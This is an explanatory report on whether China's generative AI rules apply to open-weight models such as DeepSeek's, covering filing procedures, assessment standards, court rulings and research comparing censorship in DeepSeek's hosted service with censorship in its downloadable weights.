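# Do China's generative AI rules bind open-weight releases such as DeepSeek's models?

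## What the Interim Measures cover

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's main regulation on generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures set rules on content and training data for anyone who offers such software to the public in mainland China.

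DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, offers its models in two forms. It runs them on its own servers as a hosted service, which people use through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. It also publishes the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without DeepSeek's involvement, modify it and offer it to others.

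The same model can be available in both forms. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, a page of licence terms for open models used in the company's cloud products, lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro and links to its licence on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That licence, the MIT License, lets anyone use, change and resell the material with almost no conditions. A customer in China can therefore pay a cloud company for answers from a DeepSeek model, or download the files and run the model themselves.

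People often call such models "open source", a loose term. *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes the release of models as a gradient between open and closed. "Open-weight" is a narrower term, meaning that the weights are public, whether or not the training data and code are.

The Interim Measures regulate services and have no article on publishing weights. They therefore bind DeepSeek's releases only if posting the weights online counts as providing a generative AI service to the public in China. It probably does not, based on the wording of the Measures, but no Chinese authority appears to have confirmed this.

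### Who counts as a provider

The first paragraph of Article 2 in the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023, official Chinese text) applies the Measures only when someone uses generative AI technology to provide the public within mainland China with a service that generates content such as text or images. A bank that runs a chatbot only for its own staff is not covered, because its staff are not the public. A Chinese company whose chatbot serves only customers abroad is not covered either.

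The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies from the Measures when they develop or use generative AI without providing generative AI services to the domestic public.

The definitions are in Article 22. In the English translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), "generative AI technology" means models and related technologies that can generate content. A provider is any organisation or person who uses the technology to offer generative AI services to others. This expressly includes services offered through programmable interfaces "and other means". A user is someone who uses the services to generate content.

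Because the definition of a provider mentions programmable interfaces, a company that sells API access is a provider even if it never deals with the people who read the output. But Article 22 has no category for developers or publishers of models, so a laboratory that only trains a model and uploads it doesn't fit neatly into any of the definitions.

Hosting the model files abroad would not settle whether the rules apply. Under Article 20, if a service provided to China from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, take this to mean blocking access to foreign websites and apps. Because Article 20 covers services based on whom they reach, a download that counted as a service would still count as one if it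 were hosted on a foreign server.

### What providers must do

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of online content, so it cannot blame an answer solely on the user. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who use the service to break the law.

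Article 7 covers training. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and take effective measures to improve the quality of their data. Article 8 adds rules for manual data labelling.

Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, but only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that people could use to spread views or organise. Penalties come mostly from other laws. Where those laws have no applicable rule, Article 21 lets authorities warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

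Articles 7 and 8 apply to model development, even before any service exists, but they bind only providers. DeepSeek is a provider because of its chatbot, so Article 7 governs the training of the model behind that chatbot. If DeepSeek then publishes the same weights, the Measures can affect what is released, although they do not regulate the release itself. A laboratory that trained an identical model but ran no service in China would have no duties under Article 7.

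Article 19 lets officials require a provider to explain its training data and how its algorithms work. They can require this of DeepSeek for a model it offers both as a service and for download, without deciding whether the Measures cover open-weight releases.

### What changed from the April 2023 draft

The draft that the CAC published for comment on 11 April 2023 had a wider scope. Its Article 2 began with 研发、利用 ("research and develop, or use"), followed by generative AI products. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) compares the draft with the final text, which keeps "use", drops "research and develop", and replaces "products" with "technology".

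PwC's client briefing *Regulatory and legislation* (2023) treats the deletion as a real narrowing, from a draft that covered those who served the domestic public directly or indirectly to a final version that covers only those who do so directly. Duan and colleagues likewise write that the change greatly reduces the compliance burden during model development.

The removal of "develop" is good evidence of the direction in which the rules changed, but it is easy to read too much into it. The draft covered developing and using products to provide services to the public in China, so a laboratory that only published weights could have argued that it was outside the draft too. But the draft would have given the CAC a basis for arguing that a developer whose model ran behind someone else's public chatbot was developing a product that serves the public. That argument is much harder to make without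 the word "develop".

The drafters also eased providers' duties. The draft required providers to "ensure" that training data was accurate and diverse, whereas the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy and diversity. The drafters dropped both a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it had produced illegal content and a requirement to verify users' real identities. The security assessment, which the draft required before any public launch, now applies only to services that meet the public-opinion test. The retraining deadline would have suited open weights poorly, because a company can retrain the model on its own servers but cannot change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

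### Whether a download is a service

One argument against treating the publication of model weights as a service is that Article 2 covers services that generate content, and a download delivers a file. The file produces nothing until somebody loads it onto a machine and enters a prompt, and the person running the machine is then generating the content. On an ordinary reading, the publisher has not generated any content for the downloader by supplying the means to generate it.

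The rest of the Measures fits this reading. Providers must sign service agreements with registered users (Article 9), protect what users type in (Article 11), keep the service stable (Article 13) and run a complaints channel (Article 15). These duties all depend on a continuing relationship with users. A publisher of weights has no registered users in this sense, cannot see their prompts and cannot suspend anyone. If publishing weights were a service, DeepSeek would breach Article 14 as soon as a stranger's copy produced banned content, and it would have no way to comply. Regulators sometimes write rules that nobody can follow, but a reading that makes compliance possible is better when the text allows one.

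The Measures could also be read to cover open-weight releases. The public in China can download the files, and the definition of generative AI technology expressly includes models. Article 22 also leaves the means of providing a service open with the words "and other means", which might include downloads. Article 1 lists national security and the public interest among the rules' aims, and a text inciting separatism does the same damage whether the model that produced it runs in a data centre or on a laptop.

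The definition of technology is weaker support than it seems for the view that the Measures cover open-weight releases. The Measures separate technology from service, and a provider uses the technology to provide a service. If a model counts as technology, releasing it hands over technology, but the Measures still require a service. The words "and other means" have the same weakness because they describe ways of providing a generative AI service, which presupposes that one exists.

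The CAC's filing records are a better argument for the wide reading. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 133 newly filed services in September and October 2026, including three generative AI services that run on phones. So the CAC can regard a model as part of a "service" even when it runs on the user's own device. The simplest argument against the wide reading, that whoever owns the computer generates the content, therefore cannot be quite right.

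Still, companies offer AI functions on phones to consumers for generating content, while a repository of weights is closer to a component that somebody must first turn into a working product. The filings do suggest that it would be hard to argue the weights were only a file if DeepSeek packaged them in an app that any phone owner in China could install and use at once.

Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a February 2025 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court on a closely related question. The case concerned a platform offering LoRA models, which are small add-ons that adapt an existing image model to a particular subject. Users had made pictures of the character Ultraman, and the company with exclusive licensing rights to the character sued. The court treated the platform's operator as a generative AI service provider and found that it had violated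 the Interim Measures. Its reasons were that the operator served end users directly, had modified an open-source model for specific uses, and profited from the content.

Those reasons place responsibility on the business that serves the user. Just Security reads the ruling as distinguishing such a business from a more neutral supplier of technology, and as suggesting that a company can move from one role to the other by modifying a model and earning money from it. This distinction helps DeepSeek as a publisher. But the case was a copyright claim against a platform, and the court did not have to decide what duties the original publisher of an open model has under the Measures.

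On balance, the narrow reading is clearly better when a developer only posts weights for download. It fits the wording of Article 2, the nature of the duties and the deletion of "develop" from the draft. The wide reading depends mostly on the purpose of the rules and on how much discretion the CAC would give itself if a release alarmed it.

### No exemption for open source

The research exclusion in Article 2 depends on whether an organisation provides generative AI services to the domestic public, regardless of the model's licence or price. If publishing weights falls outside the Measures, this is because it is not a service, not because the model is open. A company that gives its weights away must still follow the Measures for any public chatbot it runs. The exclusion also covers a university that keeps its model secret, as long as it offers no such service.

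PwC found the exclusion imprecisely worded. The Measures don't cover services that aren't offered to the public, whoever provides them, so the list of excluded institutions adds little. PwC guessed that the drafters wanted to leave room for separate rules for those institutions later.

*Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) compares Chinese rules with the EU's AI Act, which expressly exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, within limits (Article 2(12)). The nearest Chinese equivalent the paper discusses is a liability clause in a model law drafted by scholars, which has no legal force.

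Kazeeva also reports a stronger claim. In an October 2025 paper in *Science*, Yue Zhu and colleagues, including experts from Alibaba's research arm and from DeepSeek, listed "presumptive regulatory exemptions for open-source AI" among the pillars of China's approach. No article of the Interim Measures creates such a presumption, though the claim may well be accurate about how Chinese regulators behave, and people at DeepSeek are in a position to know. A company that relied on the presumption would be relying on the regulator's restraint.

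### Official statements and the current text

The CAC does not appear to have said publicly whether releasing weights is a service. The official Q&A on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, says that they regulate generative AI services, which favours the narrow reading. It then repeats the scope and definitions almost word for word, without mentioning open source or weights.

Chinese legal scholars have written a good deal about open models, but mainly about what the rules should be. Qin Ruibiao of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics argues in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (秦, 2024) that the Measures rest on ideas from an earlier period of AI and do not yet fit an industry in which one large model supports many applications. *从代码开源到权重开放* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) traces the move from open code to open weights and calls for legal rules suited to it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of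 Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) surveys this literature and finds growing support for stricter treatment of the most capable models, though this support had not led to legislation by August 2026. None of these works appears to settle whether an upload is already a service under Article 2. The many proposals for new rules on publication are a mild sign that scholars do not think the existing rules govern it.

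The 2023 text still applies. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 cites the Interim Measures as the basis for its filing work, with 1,245 services filed by the end of October, and there is no sign that the government has amended or replaced them. In July 2026 the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) opened a second consultation, until 2 August, on a revision of a related regulation, which covers internet information services in general. According to *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), a summary by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the draft has 94 articles and a new section on "intelligent information services". Like the Interim Measures, that section applies to services, in this case internet information services provided using AI.

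## Who must file when DeepSeek's weights are used in China

Whether a company must file depends on the service it provides. DeepSeek must file for its own chatbot, and a company that builds a public chatbot in China on DeepSeek's weights usually has to deal with the regulator in its own name. A firm that runs the weights only for its staff does not have to file. The Interim Measures do not provide for filing the weights themselves. But officials test the model as well as the finished product, so developers have a reason to prepare a model for the tests before they publish it.

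### The filing procedure

Two national registers can list a generative AI product. The older one records algorithms. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide by 李 and 徐 for the Chinese law firm Guantao, quotes the rule that a provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and other details within ten working days of launch. The newer register lists generative AI services, and a "large model filing" usually means an entry in it. The two overlap because Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers back to the algorithm rules, a continuity that ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* points out.

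There is also a lighter route, which this section calls local registration. It is for public apps that directly call the capabilities of a model already on file, "through an API or other means". Local offices of the CAC handle it, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025), which reports 611 filed services and 306 registered apps at the start of November 2025. (The export registration that the Ministry of Commerce requires is a different record.)

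All this applies only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. 李 and 徐 cite an older rule whose examples include forums, chat rooms, live streaming and mini-programs. Companies seem to read the category broadly. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the CAC's records up to April 2025, found entries for IKEA's shopping assistant and for a generator of dance videos.

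A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for a large model filing:

1. The company notifies the CAC's office in its province and receives a form.
2. It prepares its documents, including a security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts for the officials.
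4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. It either passes the application to the national CAC or sends it back, in which case the company must change the documents or the model.
6. The CAC carries out its own review and technical evaluation, then issues a filing number or makes the company apply again.

The guide gives the same steps for local registration, but without the security assessment report. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average time for full filing to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

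The company must supply two test accounts, one with its extra moderation on and one with it off. Officials can use the second to see what the model produces without the service-level filter, the software around a hosted model that blocks or deletes prompts and answers.

### What the tests measure

The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and other violations of "socialist core values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

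The provider builds its own banks of test questions and has to update them at least once a month. The standard's appendix sets these minimums:

| What the test checks | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
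| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model that refuses every sensitive question is unlikely to pass the last test. The test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse only one in twenty. Its answers to politically sensitive questions must also be acceptable under the first test. A developer who wants to pass both tests therefore has a reason to train the model to give approved answers rather than just refuse.

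The 90% threshold appears in the main text of the standard, while the 95% and 5% thresholds appear only in the appendix, as reference methods. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. CSET's editors say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fast Chinese companies release models. But the introduction lists filing and registration among the standard's purposes, so a company that ignored the standard would put its application at risk.

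The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Taken literally, this means that a company whose model falls short of the mark cannot reach it by adding a filter. It has to change the weights or start from weights that already pass.

Some other requirements are difficult to meet for a company that has downloaded someone else's model. Providers must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A start-up using DeepSeek's weights cannot do this for the original training because it has no access to DeepSeek's training data. The standard contains no guidance on how such a company should comply.

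For models that run on a user's device, the standard also requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, screen the output with keyword lists, keep safety logs and send updates when the device is online. These duties suit a packaged product better than weights alone, which have no activation step, log or update channel.

### What DeepSeek has filed

DeepSeek is on the CAC's list of generative AI services that had completed filing by 31 March 2025, according to the Xinhua report *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (CGTN, 2025). Trivium China counted three DeepSeek entries across the two registers in April 2025.

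Neither CGTN nor Trivium's article gives the names, numbers or dates of these entries, or identifies the legal entity that filed them. These details remain unconfirmed, as do any entries DeepSeek has added since. They should be public, because the CAC requires apps to show the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product details page.

It is also uncertain whether the entries cover particular model versions. According to Trivium, the CAC publishes each entry's number and date, the product's name, owner and province, sometimes a short description, and the app or website where people use it, but there is no field for the version. DeepSeek had published more than three models by April 2025, so it evidently did not have one entry for each. An entry for a service or algorithm probably stays in place when the company replaces the model behind it.

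The standard requires providers to repeat their in-house safety assessment after an important update, and the algorithm rules give them ten working days to report changes to the information on file. Neither requires a completely new filing for each new model version. Whether DeepSeek has updated its entries for its later models is unconfirmed.

DeepSeek is more than one company, so it matters who filed. DeepSeek's (2026) terms of use for its chatbot name Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. as the operator. Tencent Cloud's *开源许可声明* (2025), a licence notice, names a different company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd., as the source of the open models. A third company, with a similar name but based in Beijing, is listed among the drafters of the security standard.

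If one company runs the chatbot and another publishes the weights, the publisher could argue that it is not a provider and that the training duties in Article 7 fall only on its sister company. A regulator would probably not accept this argument. The chatbot company's own account of its training methods, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, describes that company as a research team with an open-source approach, which makes the two companies hard to separate.

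China's rules on "deep synthesis", an earlier term for AI-generated media and text, could also require a model's developer to file. They require algorithm filing from both the providers of such services and their "technical supporters". DeepSeek clearly fits the second description when it offers its API. It might also fit when it posts weights, if supplying a model counts as supporting every service later built on it. That reading seems strained, since the publisher may not know that the service exists, but the wording of the filing duty that 李 and 徐 quote does not exclude it.

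### One set of weights, four uses

When DeepSeek runs its own chatbot on a model it has published, its operating company is the chatbot's provider. The company must complete a full filing and meet all the duties that the Interim Measures impose on content, training data, user agreements and complaints. DeepSeek's terms of use reflect several of these duties. Under the terms, DeepSeek may review users' behaviour through "risk filtering mechanisms" and databases of illegal content, and users may opt out of having their conversations used for training.

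A manufacturer in Suzhou downloads the same weights and runs them on its own servers to help its engineers write reports. No one here is a provider under the Interim Measures, because the manufacturer does not serve the public. 李 and 徐 conclude that purely internal use needs neither filing nor local registration "at present". The manufacturer must still follow China's general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If it later opens the tool to customers, it becomes a provider.

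If a start-up in Shanghai puts the model behind a public chatbot, the start-up is the provider and has to moderate content, handle complaints and protect what users type in. If it buys access through DeepSeek's API, and DeepSeek's filing covers the model, local registration should be enough. DeepSeek remains a provider too, because it sells the API access. The *DeepSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) make developers legally responsible for the applications they build, but a contract between two companies cannot cancel duties that either owes the state.

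The start-up's obligation is less clear if it downloads the weights. Running an unchanged copy might count as calling a filed model by "other means". But DeepSeek cannot correct or withdraw that copy, so the regulator learns little from DeepSeek's filing about how the start-up's chatbot behaves. Once the start-up has trained the model further, it is hard to argue that the app calls the model DeepSeek filed. A cautious start-up would plan for a full filing, at least if it has modified the weights.

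Other companies have filed for products built on someone else's model. Mercedes-Benz passed the national review in its own name for an in-car assistant that uses a model from Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). Trivium found 971 entries with "large model" in their names and guessed that most were lightly modified copies of models such as DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. That guess fits a system in which the company offering a product to the public files for itself.

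Regulators have also enforced the rules against companies that offer AI services to the public. 李 and 徐 report that in the first half of 2024, the internet regulator in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without the required assessment and filing, and ordered them to stop. It gave a similar order to a small studio that offered access to ChatGPT. 李 and 徐 describe no measures against the developers of the models.

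Finally, a developer in Brazil might download the weights and offer a chatbot to Brazilians. The Interim Measures would impose no filing or content duties on the developer, or on DeepSeek for that chatbot, because the chatbot isn't offered to the public in mainland China. That would change if the developer opened it to people in China.

### The advantage of a filed model

A developer who only publishes weights may not have to file anything, but the rules for its customers can still give it a reason to file. The most explicit example was a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in early 2024. It barred companies from serving the public with an unregistered third-party foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt). Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes that research and development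 were exempt.

The document was not legally enforceable, but Geopolitechs expected companies to follow it because it was the only detailed guide to the security assessments that the Interim Measures required. Geopolitechs also warned that enforcing the clause would hurt the many Chinese start-ups building on Meta's Llama 2. The clause gave Chinese laboratories a commercial reason to file, because other companies could not safely use an unfiled model in public products.

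The current standard, from 2025, is based on the 2024 document but omits its ban on unfiled models. The nearest clause says only that providers "should" disclose which foundation model they use, and the appendix treats this disclosure as an optional item in the assessment. It is unconfirmed whether officials still apply the 2024 ban when they review applications.

Most of the incentive remains without the clause. Only an app that calls a filed model can use local registration and skip the security assessment report. A start-up will also prefer weights that already pass the 90% mark to weights it must retrain, because the mark applies to the model's direct output.

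DeepSeek has to meet that mark for its own chatbot anyway. It could in principle train a compliant model for the chatbot and publish a less restricted one, because the standard sets no requirements for published files themselves. But it would have to maintain two versions, and the published one would be less useful to companies in China.

### Liability after the Ultraman ruling

A company that builds on open weights can also face claims from private parties. 李 and 徐 report that the platform operator in the Ultraman case had built its service on Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and that the rights holder argued the operator had directly infringed its copyright.

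The court rejected that claim because the operator had taken no part in uploading or sharing the pictures and had no common intent with the users who did. But it found the operator liable for contributory infringement because the operator had helped others infringe by failing to take reasonable care. The court described a generative AI service provider as both a content producer and a platform manager.

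According to Just Security, the court expected the operator to have sufficient understanding of what its service generated because the operator had modified the model and profited from the output. A start-up that fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights and charges the public for the result would be in much the same position, and could not defend itself just by saying that someone else had trained the original model.

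DeepSeek's API terms describe its platform as "neutral, basic model technology services" that cannot determine how developers use them. This wording would help DeepSeek present itself as a supplier of technology, although a court would look at what the company actually does. The API terms do not govern downloaded weights, but a publisher that only posts files could make the same argument more strongly, since it has even less control over any particular app.

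## Censorship in DeepSeek's hosted service and in its weights

DeepSeek's models refuse many questions about Chinese politics or answer them with the government's line. The company can cause this by filtering its hosted service or by training the model to do it. The filters run only on DeepSeek's servers, so they don't affect downloaded copies. Censorship from training is in the weights, so it stays wherever the model runs.

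Researchers have found censorship in both DeepSeek's hosted service and its weights. The censorship in the weights matters more for the legal question, because it could be evidence that Chinese law requires published models to be censored. But the weights may be censored only because DeepSeek published the model it trained for its chatbot.

### Telling filters from training

The basic test is to put the same questions to DeepSeek's official app and to the same model running on someone else's computers. If the app blocks a question that the downloaded model answers, a filter is the likely cause. If both give the same refusal, the cause is probably in the weights. Both copies must be the same version, and the outside host must not add its own filters or system prompt. Testers also need to repeat each question, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

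These conditions are hard to meet. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) tested R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, in the official app and on Hugging Face's servers. The full R1 was too big for the researchers' own computers, so they ran a smaller model there. They reported tactics that promote the Chinese government's official line in all three places. They also warned against looking only for refusals, since propaganda can work by stressing some facts and leaving out others.

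### Filters on DeepSeek's website

The most detailed study of the filters is *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026). They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put these 240 prompts to five Chinese chatbots, five times each, between 9 and 16 March 2025. DeepSeek's website was running its general-purpose model V3, with web search switched on. The researchers decrypted the traffic between their browser and the servers, so they could see text that the website never displayed.

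DeepSeek's filters blocked 88 of the 240 prompts at least once. Of those, 28 were in English and 30 were in each Chinese script. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186, Kimi 117, Alibaba's Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

DeepSeek blocked some prompts before the model began to answer, some after the web search, and most while the answer was appearing. The input filter blocked the same questions in all five runs. The output filter was less consistent because it depended on what the model wrote. "Who is the leader of China?" often triggered it, since a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. DeepSeek's server had usually sent most of an answer before the filter replaced it with an error message. In those cases the model was answering the question, and only the filter stopped the user from reading the answer.

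The model itself also refused 36 times in 1,200 attempts, always in the same words. Ablove and colleagues treated these refusals separately from the filters. They note that the open versions of the models do not have the filters.

In February 2025 they had also tested the chatbots from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and DeepSeek's input filter worked consistently in all three. The Interim Measures did not require such filtering for users outside mainland China, so a DeepSeek product can be censored even where the rules do not apply. DeepSeek may have used the same filter worldwide because one system was easier to run.

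### R1 outside DeepSeek's servers

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied censorship in R1's weights. They wanted questions that R1 censors but other models answer. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics did not serve, because many of the prompts were harmful in themselves and OpenAI's o3-mini-high rejected about 83% of them too. The researchers therefore built their own set:

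1. They collected 1,965 articles from an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet, kept by the news organisation China Digital Times, and used the site's content to define 96 sensitive topics.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these topics and gathered others from Reddit and Twitter.
3. They removed every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe.
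4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those that it censored.

This left about 10,030 English prompts, roughly nine in ten of them from Reddit and Twitter.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers counted a response as censored if R1 skipped the reasoning and either gave a stock answer favourable to China (Type 1) or refused outright (Type 2). Type 1 made up 97.3% of censored responses, and Type 2 the other 2.7%. In one Type 1 response, to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 said that Taiwan had always been part of China and predicted reunification. One Type 2 refusal has exactly the wording that Ablove and colleagues recorded on DeepSeek's website, which is good evidence that the website's refusals came from the model too.

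Naseh and colleagues report that R1 behaves this way even when people run it privately, without DeepSeek's filters. They found much more censorship in its answers to direct questions than in other tasks, and none when they asked it to summarise or translate the deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects.

They then translated the prompts into three other languages and tried the English ones on other models:

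| Model | Language | Censored responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100%, by selection |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.34% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.40% |
| Six smaller DeepSeek models trained on R1's outputs | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | English | 0.13%, clear refusals only |

The researchers ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where it gave 1,296 stock answers (12.92%) and 48 refusals (0.48%). Most of the refusals were about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

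### What the selected prompts can show

The 100% figure for R1 in English results from how the researchers built the set, so it doesn't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general. The way they built the set also makes the comparison with V3 unfair, because it excluded any question that V3 censored and R1 answered.

V3's 13.4% shows that V3 answered most of the questions R1 would not, but it doesn't show that V3 censors less overall, because the questions were chosen from those R1 had censored. Suppose two models each censor 500 of 1,000 questions, with 100 in common. If a researcher keeps only the 500 that the first model censored, the first model scores 100% and the second 20%, although they censor equally often.

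Limited independent evidence suggests that R1 is stricter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with ten questions on Taiwan's sovereignty. R1 passed none in either Chinese or English, while DeepSeek Chat, an earlier model, passed five in Chinese. In that test, R1 also wrote the official position into its reasoning, so an empty reasoning section is not the only sign of censorship.

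Naseh and colleagues ran a second test that gives a fairer picture of R1 itself. They had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and counted all 2,880 of R1's responses, censored or not. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of those on 86. Its lowest rate was 66.67%, on the Great Leap Forward. The researchers chose these topics because they are sensitive in China, so the rates shouldn't be generalised to all political topics, but they do show that R1's censorship is not an artefact of the selected prompts.

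### A conflicting result

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) ran almost exactly the test that distinguishes censorship by a service's filters from censorship in a model's weights, and got a different result. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to R1 on DeepSeek's own service, to R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud business AWS, and to six other models. They then measured how far each model's answers differed from the rest, using a numerical comparison of meaning and AI judges.

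R1 on DeepSeek's service stood out clearly, but the AWS version did not. On 100 questions about sensitive US politics, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable. Taken alone, these results would suggest that most of R1's censorship came from DeepSeek's servers.

That result is hard to reconcile with the rates of over 90% that Naseh and colleagues found. The different measures may explain part of the gap, since Arbabi and Kerschbaum scored distance from other models, while Naseh and colleagues judged each response on its own. A host's setup or a different model version can also change the answers. Neither study shows which of these mattered. R1dacted is still better evidence about the weights because it classified thousands of individual responses, and the stock phrases in them are hard to attribute to an outside host. But the AWS result is a good reason not to assume that every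 copy of R1 censors as much as the one Naseh and colleagues tested.

### Other measurements, including V4

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's R1, a later version of it (R1-0528), and V3.1 with four US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. This ratio does not show how common such answers were, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 gave them in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese responses to one set of questions.

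CAISI later used a larger set of questions and scored models by the average share of party talking points they agreed with. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, at about 26% in Chinese. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about the same in Chinese but only 7% in English. These scores are not comparable with those from September, or with Naseh and colleagues' rates, which count censored responses.

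The US government has an interest in these results, and the Commerce Secretary presented the September evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI", but academic work is consistent with them. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. The five models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time and were completely inaccurate 6% to 10% of the time.

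Reviewers for *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and found propaganda framing in 78% of DeepSeek's answers and factual errors in 34%. The comparison with AWS separates the filter from the weights more directly than either of these studies does.

There is much less evidence on V4, DeepSeek's 2026 generation of models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost. The AI company CTGT tested the smaller V4 Flash with 152 pairs of similar prompts, in which one prompt was about China and the other was not. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that V4 Flash refused sensitive questions or gave answers that whitewashed China's record, such as that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Albergotti gives no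 overall rate of such responses and does not say whether CTGT ran the weights itself, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour is present in the downloadable weights.

### Modified versions of DeepSeek's models

Outside groups have retrained R1 to answer questions that it suppresses. They had to change the model's weights because training does not create a separate filter that they could switch off. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so retraining can also affect other abilities (Lin 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*).

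The best-known modified version is R1-1776, from the US search company Perplexity AI. Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 prompts and found no stock answers or refusals. Perplexity says the model performs about as well as R1 on reasoning and other benchmarks.

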